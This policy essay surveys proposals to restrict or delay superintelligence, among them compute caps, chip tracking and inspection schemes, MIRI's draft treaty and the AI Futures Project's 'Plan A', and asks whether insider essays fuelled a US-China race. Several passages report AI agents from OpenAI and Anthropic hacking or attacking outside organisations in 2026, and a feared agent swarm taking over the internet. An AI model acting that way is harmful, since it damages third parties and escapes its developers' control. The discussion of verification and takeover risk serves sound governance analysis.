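*A Narrow Path*, which the campaign group ControlAI published in 2024, would ban anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. It would also ban some routes to superintelligence, such as AI systems that improve other AI systems. A single international body would carry out all frontier development.

Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, endorses that plan but thinks it needs more political will than his own proposal. Anthony Aguirre is a physicist who runs the Future of Life Institute, which he and Tegmark helped found. His test for what counts as a tool is clearer. He thinks the greatest danger comes from systems that combine high autonomy, broad generality and superior intelligence. A self-driving car is autonomous but narrow, and a brilliant adviser that only answers questions has little autonomy, so both could be acceptable. Under his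 proposal, anyone who built a system with all three qualities would be liable for any harm it did, even without negligence, and executives could in some cases face criminal charges.

Aguirre would prevent superintelligence by limiting computing power. No model could use more than 10²⁷ FLOP (single arithmetic operations) in total, or run faster than 10²⁰ FLOP per second. He admits that this approach is crude. Unless the limits were very low, they would probably not prevent an AGI powerful enough to do serious damage, so he adds liability and regulation.

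Chips could help enforce the limits. Each would carry a secret key for signing messages, and an inspector could estimate its location by timing its replies. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 3,000 kilometres in a hundredth of a second, so a chip that replies within that time can be at most 1,500 kilometres away, since the signal must go there and back. Chips could also be designed to connect only to approved chips, or to stop working unless somebody regularly renewed their licence. Several governments could share control of the licences so that none could issue them alone.

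### What inspectors would need to see

Inspections can reveal too much as well as too little. Katzke and Futerman take this point from the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who asked why arms control is so rare when arms races are so expensive. An inspector has to see enough to know that a country is keeping its promise, but someone who checks that an army has no missiles of one type may also learn which weapons it does have. Because that knowledge could help an enemy, a government may prefer to pay for an arms race.

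Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argued in later work that this problem is worst when a technology's military uses look like its civilian ones, and when armies and economies depend heavily on it. Inspectors then have to look more closely and are more likely to see something secret. General-purpose AI has both features. The same model can help write an advertisement or plan an air raid, so Katzke and Futerman expect a treaty covering all AI to fail.

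The critics are more hopeful about a treaty that covers only superintelligence. Nobody depends on superintelligence yet, and building it would require the very largest data centres, which satellites can see. Governments could keep the computers that train new models at separate sites from those that run military AI, so that inspectors could visit the training sites without learning about the military ones.

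The checks also wouldn't have to be perfect. Suppose an American president thinks there is a 60% chance that China is keeping its promise, and that American checks would catch a violation 70% of the time and never raise a false alarm. If the checks find nothing, the president should raise the estimate to 83%. That is above the 80% confidence a state needs to hold back even in the case discussed earlier, where defeat is as bad as doom.

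Several weak checks can also detect more violations together than any one of them would alone. Katzke and Futerman suggest combining satellites with whistleblowers, outside auditors and controls built into chips. Two independent methods that each detect half of all violations would together detect three quarters. But detection also has to be fast enough, because a 70% chance of finding a secret project within two years is of little use if the project can finish in six months.

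Katzke and Futerman's claim that a superintelligence project would stand out looks weaker in 2026, because companies build the largest data centres for commercial AI. A treaty might forbid the next version of a product that millions of customers already use. Satellites could find a data centre, but inspectors would still need to know what its chips were doing.

*Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from a UN advisory board, nevertheless names computing power as one of the most promising things to check, because frontier AI requires it. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack (2025) also describes workable methods, but expects severe political obstacles to detailed rules for AI in weapons and other mobile devices. That expectation broadly supports Katzke and Futerman's decision to leave ordinary military AI out of the treaty.

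### Better algorithms and scattered chips

Katzke and Futerman concede in a footnote that compliance with a superintelligence treaty would be harder to check if better algorithms reduced the computing power a project needs, or if developers learned to spread training across many sites. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) try to deal with both problems in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work for MIRI, which had earlier published *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, to illustrate what governments might sign.

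The United States and China would lead the agreement and at first be the only members of its executive council. Nobody could train a model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring. The upper limit is very low, about a quarter of the 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP that DeepSeek used to train R1. People could keep using existing models.

Spreading training across many sites is less of a problem if inspectors count chips instead of looking for large buildings. Under the agreement, nobody could keep more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, together outside a monitored site. Sixteen cost about $500,000 in 2025, and they would have to run for years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. Intelligence agencies and police would look for existing chips using sales records, electricity use, informers and inspections. New chips would be easier to track because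 so few companies make them.

Scher and colleagues would not rely on controls built into the chips, at least at first. The technology is immature, and an owner could refuse to update a chip's software, so inspectors would need continuing physical access.

Better algorithms are harder to deal with. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen by a factor of three each year. Suppose a dangerous project needs 100,000 chips today. The table shows how many chips it would need later at that rate, and at a slower rate that restrictions on research might achieve.

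| Years from now | Chips needed if algorithms improve 3 times a year | Chips needed if they improve 1.5 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| 3 | 3,700 | 29,600 |
| 5 | 410 | 13,200 |
| 10 | 2 | 1,700 |

The project would fit within the 16-chip limit after about eight years at the historical rate, or more than 21 at the slower rate. These figures exclude improvements in chips, which would shorten both periods, and sudden discoveries such as the transformer. That design, which is behind today's language models, reduced the computing power needed by a factor of about seven in one step.

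Algorithmic progress also weakens Aguirre's limit, which is 1,000 times MIRI's. At the historical rate, better algorithms would make up that difference in little more than six years. Limits on computing power can therefore delay superintelligence by several years, but a halt lasting decades also requires slower research.

Scher and colleagues would ban research that makes general AI more capable or makes their proposed agreement harder to verify. They dislike the idea but see no alternative. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, few enough for governments to interview many of them and encourage whistleblowers. Even so, governments would find it much harder to monitor what a researcher is working on at home than to count chips.

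Scher and colleagues also address the objection that a country that already had many chips could openly abandon the agreement and perhaps build superintelligence before others could stop it. Such a breakout might take ten years or more if every country scrapped its AI chips and the factories that make them, but the world would lose the AI it already uses. Scher and colleagues would keep the chips and rely on inspections and on other countries' willingness to step in. Aschenbrenner assumed that breakout would be quick, but this discussion suggests that governments could make it slow if they were willing to give up existing AI.

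The proposal has other serious drawbacks. Scher and colleagues accept that America would give up its lead, that inspections might expose secrets, and that governments could abuse their new powers. They consider this less dangerous than letting a handful of people control the first superintelligence. Readers who share their expectation that uncontrolled superintelligence would probably kill everyone will find these drawbacks easy to accept, but readers who put the chance at 1% may not.

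In November 2025, MIRI thought its draft agreement would be sufficient if governments adopted it immediately. The agreement was meant to stop AI progress before AI could automate its own research. After that point, governments would have to control how people used existing models as well as how companies trained new ones. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) still recommended the agreement in May. Two months later, Anthropic had models that METR thought might already have crossed a warning threshold for speeding up AI research. An agreement signed now might therefore need more intrusive inspections than MIRI's draft provides for.

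### "Plan A"

The AI Futures Project, a non-profit led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, wants to delay superintelligence without stopping AI. In July 2026, the group announced its "Plan A" in *AI 2040* and called it a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the United States and China agree to hold it back until 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group does not think people can prevent superintelligence but thinks they can slow it down enough to prepare.

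*AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026) summarises how this would work. The two governments would track 98.5% of AI chips in audited data centres and let each other see what those centres were doing. AI would advance quickly in the early 2030s, then development would pause mid-decade at the level of a human genius so that researchers could work on alignment. Companies would then deploy millions of AI systems at that level. The plan assumes that the technology for checking compliance would take one or two years to develop, and that computing power would remain traceable for about ten years.

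Scher and colleagues warn that the danger depends on the number of hidden chips, not their share of the total. If the world had 20 million advanced chips, missing 1.5% of them could leave 300,000 hidden. A secret project of that size might overtake everybody under a near-total ban, but it would gain much less under Plan A, because it would be competing with countries that openly ran millions of chips and very capable AI.

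This is the best answer to Aschenbrenner in any of these proposals because it meets his condition for stable arms control. Both countries would keep the AI equivalent of thousands of warheads. It works less well if a secret project crosses a threshold that the others are deliberately staying below. A slightly better AI might then start an intelligence explosion, and its owner would have advanced factories and robots ready to use.

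Keeping so many chips also makes an open breakout more dangerous, because if the deal collapsed, the race would resume with far more computing power than before. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the plan's authors, calls such a stockpile "dry tinder" and warns that a badly designed slowdown could end in a faster and riskier takeoff. The same author puts the chance of a "great future" at 95% if governments carry out Plan A well for ten years, but that estimate does not measure how likely they are to do so. A reader of Forethought, the newsletter of a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, noted that nobody knows how quickly a defector could gain a decisive advantage, and asked whether governments should slow chip production too.

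The AI Futures Project also describes a "Plan S", in which governments shut down much more of the industry, and concedes that it might be better than Plan A. Another variant would restrict the supply of chips and let research continue. One person who worked on the scenario thinks this alone could often gain 15 to 30 years. He may be right if about 90% of progress in algorithms depends on large amounts of computing power, as another participant in the discussion of the project's announcement argued. A shortage of chips would then slow that progress below its historical rate.

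Other participants were less confident that limits on data centres would work. One feared that researchers would discover and publish an algorithm efficient enough to produce superintelligence on modest hardware. He wanted to make spreading such knowledge a serious crime and to have the United States and China station officials in each other's laboratories. The AI Futures Project replied that its plan already included significant efforts to slow algorithmic progress, and that secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge the risks.

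Someone else pointed out that under the proposal for shared secrecy, both governments would know the algorithm, and each could run it without the other finding out. The agreement would survive only if both feared superintelligence enough not to run the algorithm, even though neither could be sure of the other. None of the proposals solves this problem. Inspectors would have nothing useful left to count, and peace would depend on governments seeing uncontrolled AGI as a threat to themselves, as Tegmark hopes they will.

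Supporters call Plan A "trustless", meaning that neither country could cheat even if it wanted to. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* uses the term in reply to critics who compared chip tracking to a global panopticon. The word is too strong for a system with some missing chips and a ten-year limit. The critics also exaggerate, because inspectors have no reason to look at home computers as long as a dangerous project needs thousands of expensive chips. That would change if algorithms kept improving as fast as they have in the past, and Scher and colleagues think governments should never let that happen.

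### A convention for the intelligence explosion

Even a perfectly verified pause leaves open who decides what happens next. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* calls Plan A only half a deal because the plan explains in detail how governments would monitor computing power but gives them no procedure for making decisions.

William MacAskill, a philosopher who works with Forethought, had proposed a way to begin in "A global convention to govern the intelligence explosion" (dated January 2026 in Forethought's *Articles by William MacAskill*). MacAskill (2026, *Idea*) would first use technical tests and a panel of experts to define a point that marks the start of the intelligence explosion. When AI reached that point, the United States would pause frontier development for one month and call an international convention, offering terms to other countries that also verifiably paused. Besides alignment,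 delegates would have to consider who may claim resources in space, what rights digital minds should have, and how to preserve democracy once machines can replace soldiers and police.

A one-month pause requires much less trust than a ten-year treaty. America could pause without losing its lead, even if it were only a few months ahead, and would not have to wait for China to agree first. The convention could also make the decisions that Plan A lacks. But a month is very short for negotiations on this scale, since those over the Baruch Plan took a year and still failed. MacAskill hopes that advanced AI could help the delegates deliberate, although they would first need to know whether they could trust its advice.

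Deciding when to start could also be difficult. A panel as uncertain as METR was about Anthropic's models would risk either stopping the industry too early or missing the beginning of the explosion. MacAskill's proposal would also do little to prevent a breakout after the month unless the convention agrees on limits that countries can check.

### Would governments accept the checks?

The most detailed plans make strong assumptions about politics. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman observes that Plan A relies on an alarmed president who can quickly take charge of the laboratories and commit America to ten years of inspections. But private companies own the data centres, Congress controls the money, and courts would hear the owners' complaints. Friedman adds that AI could further concentrate power in China's party-state even if China never led the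 world in AI.

A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement doubted that the companies would still own their AI by then. He argued that a government that feared superintelligence enough to sign such a deal would take over the companies, and one that did not believe in superintelligence would see no reason for the deal. If he is right, restraint could lead to the same national project that Aschenbrenner wanted for the race, with the dangers to democracy that Aschenbrenner's critics described.

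*Local detours on a narrow path* concluded that *A Narrow Path* would probably struggle in China because it rests on unrealistic assumptions about one-party government. Inspectors can count chips in both the United States and China, but independent auditors and whistleblowers have much less protection in China. The American government might therefore demand more physical inspections than the Chinese government wants to allow.

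Rendall and colleagues also ask whether states would accept the necessary monitoring. They suggest that steering AI towards uses that favour defence may be more feasible than limiting what it can do. Scher and colleagues support better defences but do not think they would be enough. Some weapons, perhaps including engineered diseases, may be much cheaper to make than to defend against, and attackers could strike before the defences were ready.

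Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments do not yet have the political will for their agreement, so they propose building up to it in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building measures. Harack likewise thinks that research and policy changes now could make later agreements cheaper and less threatening to national security. This preparation does not require America or China to stop anything or to trust the other. The AI Futures Project estimates that a government that put off the preparation until it wanted a treaty would then need another year or two before it could check its rival's compliance.

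## Did insider urgency help or hurt the case for international restraint?

Scher and colleagues accept that governments do not yet have the political will for an agreement on superintelligence. "Situational Awareness" and "Machines of Loving Grace" may have made that will harder to build by giving officials a reason to speed up and dismiss treaties. But they may also have helped, because governments rarely negotiate over something they regard as science fiction, and warnings from inside the industry are harder to dismiss as fiction.

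If the essays hurt the case for international restraint, we would expect to find officials who took up the race after reading them or used their arguments to refuse limits. Evidence that the essays helped would be officials who opened talks because insiders had convinced them that superintelligence was close and hard to control. The essays could have had both effects, even on the same official.

If an official names an essay, that is good evidence of its influence. More often, a policy only came after the essays and resembles them, which is weak evidence if the policy was likely anyway. For example, suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that the essays influenced the White House, and that talk of a race with China was 95% likely if they did and 90% likely if they didn't. Hearing such talk should raise that person's estimate to only about 51%.

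### The Manhattan Project recommendation

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI (quoted in Rendall et al.) in November 2024, five months after Aschenbrenner's essay and one month after Amodei's. The commission wanted Congress to fund long-term contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies and the Pentagon to give their supplies its highest priority rating, but neither measure dealt with alignment.

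Aschenbrenner had also called for a national project and compared his circle to the physicists behind the atomic bomb. But the only link between his essay and the commission's report is this resemblance. Rendall and colleagues cite both without connecting them, and Lovely found that the report hardly discussed AGI outside the recommendation.

The commission could easily have found the idea elsewhere. Altman had warned intelligence officials about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" seven years earlier. Jacob Helberg, the commissioner who told Reuters that China was racing, advises Alex Karp, who runs the defence software company Palantir. Karp has argued that either America will own AI or China and Russia will, according to Transformer.

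If the commission did borrow from Aschenbrenner, it borrowed selectively. He wanted America to have a long lead partly so that it could use some of it to work on safety, but the commission called for the race without including a pause for that work. Mowshowitz had feared that hurried readers would make this mistake.

There is a little direct evidence that people close to power read "Situational Awareness". Ivanka Trump, Donald Trump's daughter, recommended it on social media in September 2024. But she had no job in her father's second administration, and her recommendation is not evidence of what anyone did after reading it.

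Amodei's attempt to influence the government is much better documented, because he addressed the government directly. Two weeks before Trump's second inauguration, Amodei (2025) wrote an article for The Wall Street Journal with Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term. They argued that the incoming administration could win America and its allies a "historic advantage" in AI, and asked for strong export controls and active AI development. The administration embraced the goal of an advantage but later loosened the controls, so it took only the advice it probably agreed with already.

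### A race without superintelligence

Aschenbrenner's premises were already familiar in Washington. Transformer reports that after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the view spread in policy circles that AGI was imminent, would arrive suddenly, and would give lasting dominance to whoever got there first. It presents the two 2024 essays as part of this thinking. It also names Eric Schmidt, who had chaired a national commission on AI, and the research institutes RAND and CSET among those who appear to have shaped the Biden administration's thinking. Transformer's main funder, the foundation then called Open Philanthropy, also funded both institutes, so Transformer's journalist had little to gain from reporting their apparent influence.

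America restricted chip sales to China two years before Amodei recommended doing so in "Machines of Loving Grace". Tarun Chhabra, one of the people responsible for the restrictions, later became Anthropic's head of national security and gave the company's Senate testimony, *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (2025).

When Trump took office, his advisers still wanted to win the AI race but largely dropped the belief in imminent superintelligence. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". David Sacks said that winning meant getting the world to use American technology instead of China's. The White House plan of July 2025, "Winning the Race", mainly pursued this kind of global dominance. It called for fewer regulations, faster construction of data centres and more AI in government,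 especially in the Pentagon, though it also recommended research into understanding and controlling AI systems.

Officials who rejected the essays' central forecast probably did not learn about the race from them. The essays also failed to convince these officials that superintelligence was a serious subject, which was necessary to help the case for restraint.

DeepSeek's influence on the same officials is easier to document. Goldstein and Salib describe "something of a panic" in the United States after R1's release, with many people calling on the government to make sure America won. Trump called DeepSeek a "wake-up call", and Sacks used R1 to defend the repeal of Biden's rules. But DeepSeek did not start the talk of a contest. Alexandr Wang of Scale AI bought a full page in The Washington Post to tell Trump that "America Must Win the AI War" the day after the inauguration, which was only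 a day after R1 came out.

The government's chip policy makes more sense as a contest for customers. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to approved buyers in China, with the American government taking a quarter of the revenue. Aschenbrenner would have seen this as helping a rival towards a decisive weapon. Sacks has argued that it is better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to have a reason to build its own. That position is sensible for someone who does not expect the winner of an intelligence explosion to dominate the world, but very odd otherwise.

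American companies have sometimes faced tighter restrictions than Chinese ones. The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) reports that the administration used export controls to take two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, off the market for weeks, and got OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. The unpublished framework behind these decisions exempts Chinese models that anyone can download. The Center is a liberal think tank critical of the administration, but a government determined to reach superintelligence first would be unlikely to hold back its own leading companies.

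In November 2025, Trump ordered the Genesis Mission, a national effort to speed up scientific research using AI and government data, and compared it to the Manhattan Project. By then the government was using the commission's analogy but had not adopted the plan that went with it.

### Calls to stop and calls to slow down

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published its Statement on Superintelligence, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely, and strong public support. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, and Andrew Yao from China. Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser, also signed.

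The group's breadth suggests that superintelligence had become a respectable political subject, as the more hopeful hypothesis predicts. But the institute, Hinton and Bengio did not need Aschenbrenner's essay to take the subject seriously. The institute had organised a call for a pause in March 2023, more than a year before he published it, and Hinton and Bengio had been warning about AI since that year too.

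The clearest case of an insider's forecast reaching a senior official involves a third text, *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo's group in which a race with China ends badly. In May 2025 Vice President JD Vance told the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat that he had read it. Douthat asked whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not do the same. He took the warning seriously enough to discuss it, but when asked about acting on it, he turned first to the argument for racing.

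American voters seem more willing than their government to slow AI development. In a Gallup survey in spring 2025, 80% of adults wanted the government to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly as a result, while 9% preferred speed. Schmidt's Special Competitive Studies Project, which campaigns for America to out-compete China, sponsored the survey, so any bias probably favored speed. The Future of Life Institute has the opposite interest, and in its own poll that autumn, 64% said that nobody should develop superintelligence until it was proven safe, or ever. Neither figure shows what people would want if China refused to slow down, the scenario that the essayists and their critics disagree about.

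In 2026 the most urgent calls for restraint came from the AI companies themselves. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*, 1,134 employees of AI labs signed a letter in July asking the American government to build the means to slow development. By September more than 1,300 had signed. OpenAI's chief scientist said that no lab had solved alignment well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed.

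On 12 September, Amodei published his proposal to slow down. After the attack by OpenAI's agents that July, he feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar motives could take over the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Altman and Elon Musk agreed with him the same day. Altman also said he would not take OpenAI public before 2027 because of safety concerns.

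Trump answered the next day. NPR's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026) reports that he accepted guardrails were possible but blamed "negative forces" for raising dangers that he said wouldn't happen. He wanted to stay ahead of China because "whoever wins AI, wins". House Speaker Mike Johnson said that if Congress rushed to regulate, "we will lose the race to China". On 8 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had already ruled out a pause "because the Chinese won't pause".

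All three men used parts of Aschenbrenner's argument. Trump repeated the claim that victory is decisive, and Bessent repeated the claim that a rival cannot be trusted to stop. Neither mentioned Aschenbrenner's view that America might need to slow down once it was ahead. Amodei had also argued, as recently as January, that authoritarian countries would carry on if the democracies stopped, and politicians were now citing this as a reason to reject his advice.

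There is no record of where they got the argument, and it is simple enough that a politician could have come up with it independently. But it is good evidence of how people use the race in practice, because they used it to reject a slowdown that the heads of America's leading AI companies were asking for.

Sacks told Altman and Amodei that if the unreleased models were frightening enough to justify slowing down, they should do so and "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". He suspected that they were partly worried about lawsuits if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack. He was right that each company could have slowed down alone, but it would then have fallen behind the others. Amodei had asked Washington for an exemption from competition law so that the companies could slow down together.

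### Talks between Washington and Beijing

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, a few weeks before "Situational Awareness" came out. That November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The essays came too late to influence the Geneva talks, and people can support human control of nuclear weapons without believing in superintelligence.

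Under Trump, the idea of cooperation at first met hostility. When Senator Bernie Sanders appeared with two Chinese scientists in Washington in spring 2026 to call for international rules on AI, conservatives accused him of "schmoozing" with Chinese officials. Transformer quotes Bessent writing that the real threat to AI safety was "letting any nation other than the United States set the global standard". Within months, Bessent was leading the US side in AI talks with China.

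The Center for American Progress thinks the incidents of that summer helped change minds. In July, both OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had hacked other organisations' systems. The Center suspects that Chinese leaders worry less about losing control of their own AI than about an American company rushing out a model under pressure from competitors and investors. Xi said at the launch of WAICO that AI must always remain under human control. If the Center has read him correctly, the American race gave China a reason to negotiate by making an accident more likely.

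Before the September talks, Chinese state television set out two conditions. The two countries would have to distinguish real security threats from ordinary technological competition, and America would have to show that its rules applied to its own companies. The broadcaster asked whether Washington should investigate companies like Anthropic before asking China to restrict its models.

This comes close to documented harm, since the broadcaster singled out Anthropic, whose chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed the entente strategy in "Machines of Loving Grace." But the broadcaster was demanding audits and disclosure, and did not object to a plan for military superiority. Anthropic's conduct in 2026 explains the choice of target at least as well as the 2024 essay does.

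The Center had hoped for five results from the talks:

1. An emergency line for urgent problems with AI.
2. An agreed definition of a genuine security threat.
3. A working group, with a date for its next meeting, on how each side tests and restricts its models.
4. A declaration that both countries should publish research on alignment and control.
5. A joint statement by the two presidents about the danger of losing control.

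After Xi's visit to Washington in late September, the governments announced a regular dialogue on AI, with its next session by November, and a channel for reporting serious incidents. These amount to the emergency line and part of the working group. There was no definition of a threat. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other.

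The White House's name for the dialogue, the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", sounds like what critics of the race had wanted, but it is misleading because neither country's announcement limits superintelligence in the usual sense. The name uses "super intelligence" because Trump disliked the term "artificial intelligence" and was replacing it throughout the government. The White House wrote that China had agreed to the change, but the Chinese version of the announcement, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints beside the American one, still refers to an "AI Dialogue" about "AI incidents".

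Both presidents had rejected the industry's calls to slow down, according to *Trump hails ‘very productive’ talks with China’s Xi* (2026). Trump said at the September meeting that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he wanted the two governments to use the dialogue to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and to avoid misunderstanding each other, while continuing to compete for supremacy, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Ten days later, after Trump and Xi had met again in Shenzhen, he announced that they had agreed to keep humans involved in all military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). That goes further than Biden's agreement, which covered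 only nuclear weapons, though such a promise is very hard to check.

These steps are small, but they are the sort of confidence-building measures that Scher and colleagues would start with. They also count against the strongest version of the case that race talk does harm, which is that it makes cooperation impossible. Trump and Bessent talked about winning throughout the year and still negotiated, though they did not discuss giving anything up. In The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, the analyst Paul Triolo judged that competition had impeded progress towards an international framework for safe AI. However, he was writing about the whole contest, in which chip controls matter much more than essays.

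### Blame among safety advocates

Many of the people most worried about losing control of AI are current or former members of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Some of them felt partly responsible for Aschenbrenner. In one online argument, a member attributed much of Aschenbrenner's influence and intellectual growth to the movement's ideas and to the mentorship of Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy. Another replied that Aschenbrenner's mentors had surely not hoped for an arms race. This person added that nuclear weapons would not exist without the physicists of the 1930s, but that it is unclear whether better ethics among physicists would have prevented the bomb.

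A harsher critic thought that because the safety movement had always tried to convince people that superintelligence was imminent and immensely powerful, it should not have been surprised when some of them ignored the warnings and tried to build it first. Someone replied that AGI did seem likely to be powerful, and asked, "Should I lie to people?" He added that much of the movement had argued against discussing AI's power in public, which he considered a mistake.

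The same people also argued about export controls, which many safety advocates had supported. One called the controls a declaration of hostility and argued that separating the two economies left each country with less to lose from an arms race and more to gain. Another thought the controls had probably made the race worse. He had come to suspect that the movement's work on AI policy did more harm than good, partly because its members celebrated the controls as a success.

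This charge has more evidence than the one about Aschenbrenner. People with ties to the safety movement helped design the controls, China retaliated, and Chinese officials still complain about the controls in talks about AI. This doesn't settle whether the controls were a mistake, because they may have delayed China by years, and anyone who expects China to race will think that delay worth some hostility.

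In 2025, Tegmark described a wider split between people who want to "race to superintelligence safely" and people who don't want to race at all. Both groups had signed a one-sentence statement in 2023 that AI posed a risk of extinction, including Amodei, Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Tegmark invited the heads of all the leading American AI companies to sign the 2025 statement on superintelligence, and none did. One employee of a leading company told Tegmark that he would have signed if he hadn't feared the professional consequences.

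Tegmark did not think money alone decided who belonged to which camp. One effective altruist was harsher, concluding that most of the movement's money, power and influence was on the side of the race. Another cited a poll of 39 members, in which 13% wanted nobody ever to build AGI, 26% wanted some kind of pause immediately, 21% wanted a pause if AI crossed a particular threshold, and only 5% wanted to accelerate AI in a safe American laboratory. The first replied that the poll did not include the large donors and organisations that mattered. The poll suggests that Amodei's position was not typical of the movement's ordinary members, though a sample of 39 volunteers cannot settle the matter.

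In September 2026, Tegmark's distinction became less clear because Amodei, Altman and Musk were now all asking for a slower pace. But they had not changed sides. Amodei said his plan would not halt the training of new models and promised it would protect America's lead.

In November some of his critics, including Tegmark, went further and signed the statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". They complained that the company warns about self-improving AI while trying to be the first to build it, and that it had given up its promise to pause.

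Amodei had defended Anthropic against this kind of criticism two months earlier. He wrote that refusing to build AI would either deprive humanity of its benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian powers, and that building it too fast would be reckless. Anthropic had therefore looked for a "middle way", aiming to show that a careful company could succeed and so get companies to compete on safety. He could also cite the access he had just promised outside evaluators.

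His defence still relies on the premise about China that he used in 2024. However, if Anthropic had stopped in 2026, OpenAI and Google would have been the companies closest to taking its place. Readers who think Anthropic is more careful than those two may still find his argument convincing, but that argument is about competition between American companies. Anthropic still puts the argument about competition with China first. It began its May 2026 paper on the subject by declaring that democracies "must lead in AI development and deployment".

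### How much can two essays explain?

Other events explain most of what happened after the essays came out, and several of them came first.

| Event | When | What it can explain without the essays |
|---|---|---|
| Technology and defence companies used China as an argument for contracts and against regulation. | From 2018 | Talk of a race in Congress, and rising military spending on AI |
| OpenAI released ChatGPT. | November 2022 | Officials' growing interest in AGI |
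| Trump won the presidential election. | November 2024 | The repeal of Biden's rules on AI |
| DeepSeek released R1. | January 2025 | New calls to beat China, including Trump's own |
| AI agents attacked real organisations. | July 2026 | The companies' calls to slow down, and some of the interest in talks |

Lobbying that invokes competition with China has the longest history. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate that restricting innovation in areas such as facial recognition would make America fall behind Chinese competitors. The Pentagon's request for AI spending rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. The lobbying has since become much better funded. In August 2025 Greg Brockman of OpenAI and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz launched a political fund that raised more than $100 million, partly to oppose policies that the fund believes would help China.

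Investors may have responded to Aschenbrenner more than officials did. Transformer reports that the hedge fund he started soon after publishing his essay "Situational Awareness" manages over $1.5 billion and invests mainly in energy companies, chips and data centres. That is small compared with the hundreds of billions of dollars that American companies are spending on data centres.

The two essays therefore probably had a small effect on American policy. The commission's recommendation is the most likely example of their influence, but Congress did not carry it out. There is also little sign that the essays helped bring about negotiations, which began before either was published and resumed after a series of alarming incidents.

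Insider urgency in the wider sense includes years of articles, testimony and private briefings by company leaders. It has had a larger effect, and so far it seems to have done somewhat more harm than good. Officials accepted the claim that AI would decide who leads the world long before they showed much interest in the claim that nobody could control it. When insiders then asked them to slow down, officials could answer that a rival would take the lead. The counterargument is that warnings from the people who build these systems are harder to ignore than anyone else's, and that politicians have had only a few months to respond to the most serious ones.

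Bessent's answer also leaves an opening, because he rejected a pause on the grounds that China would not join one. The Center for American Progress points out that a willing China could change that calculation. America might still refuse, however.
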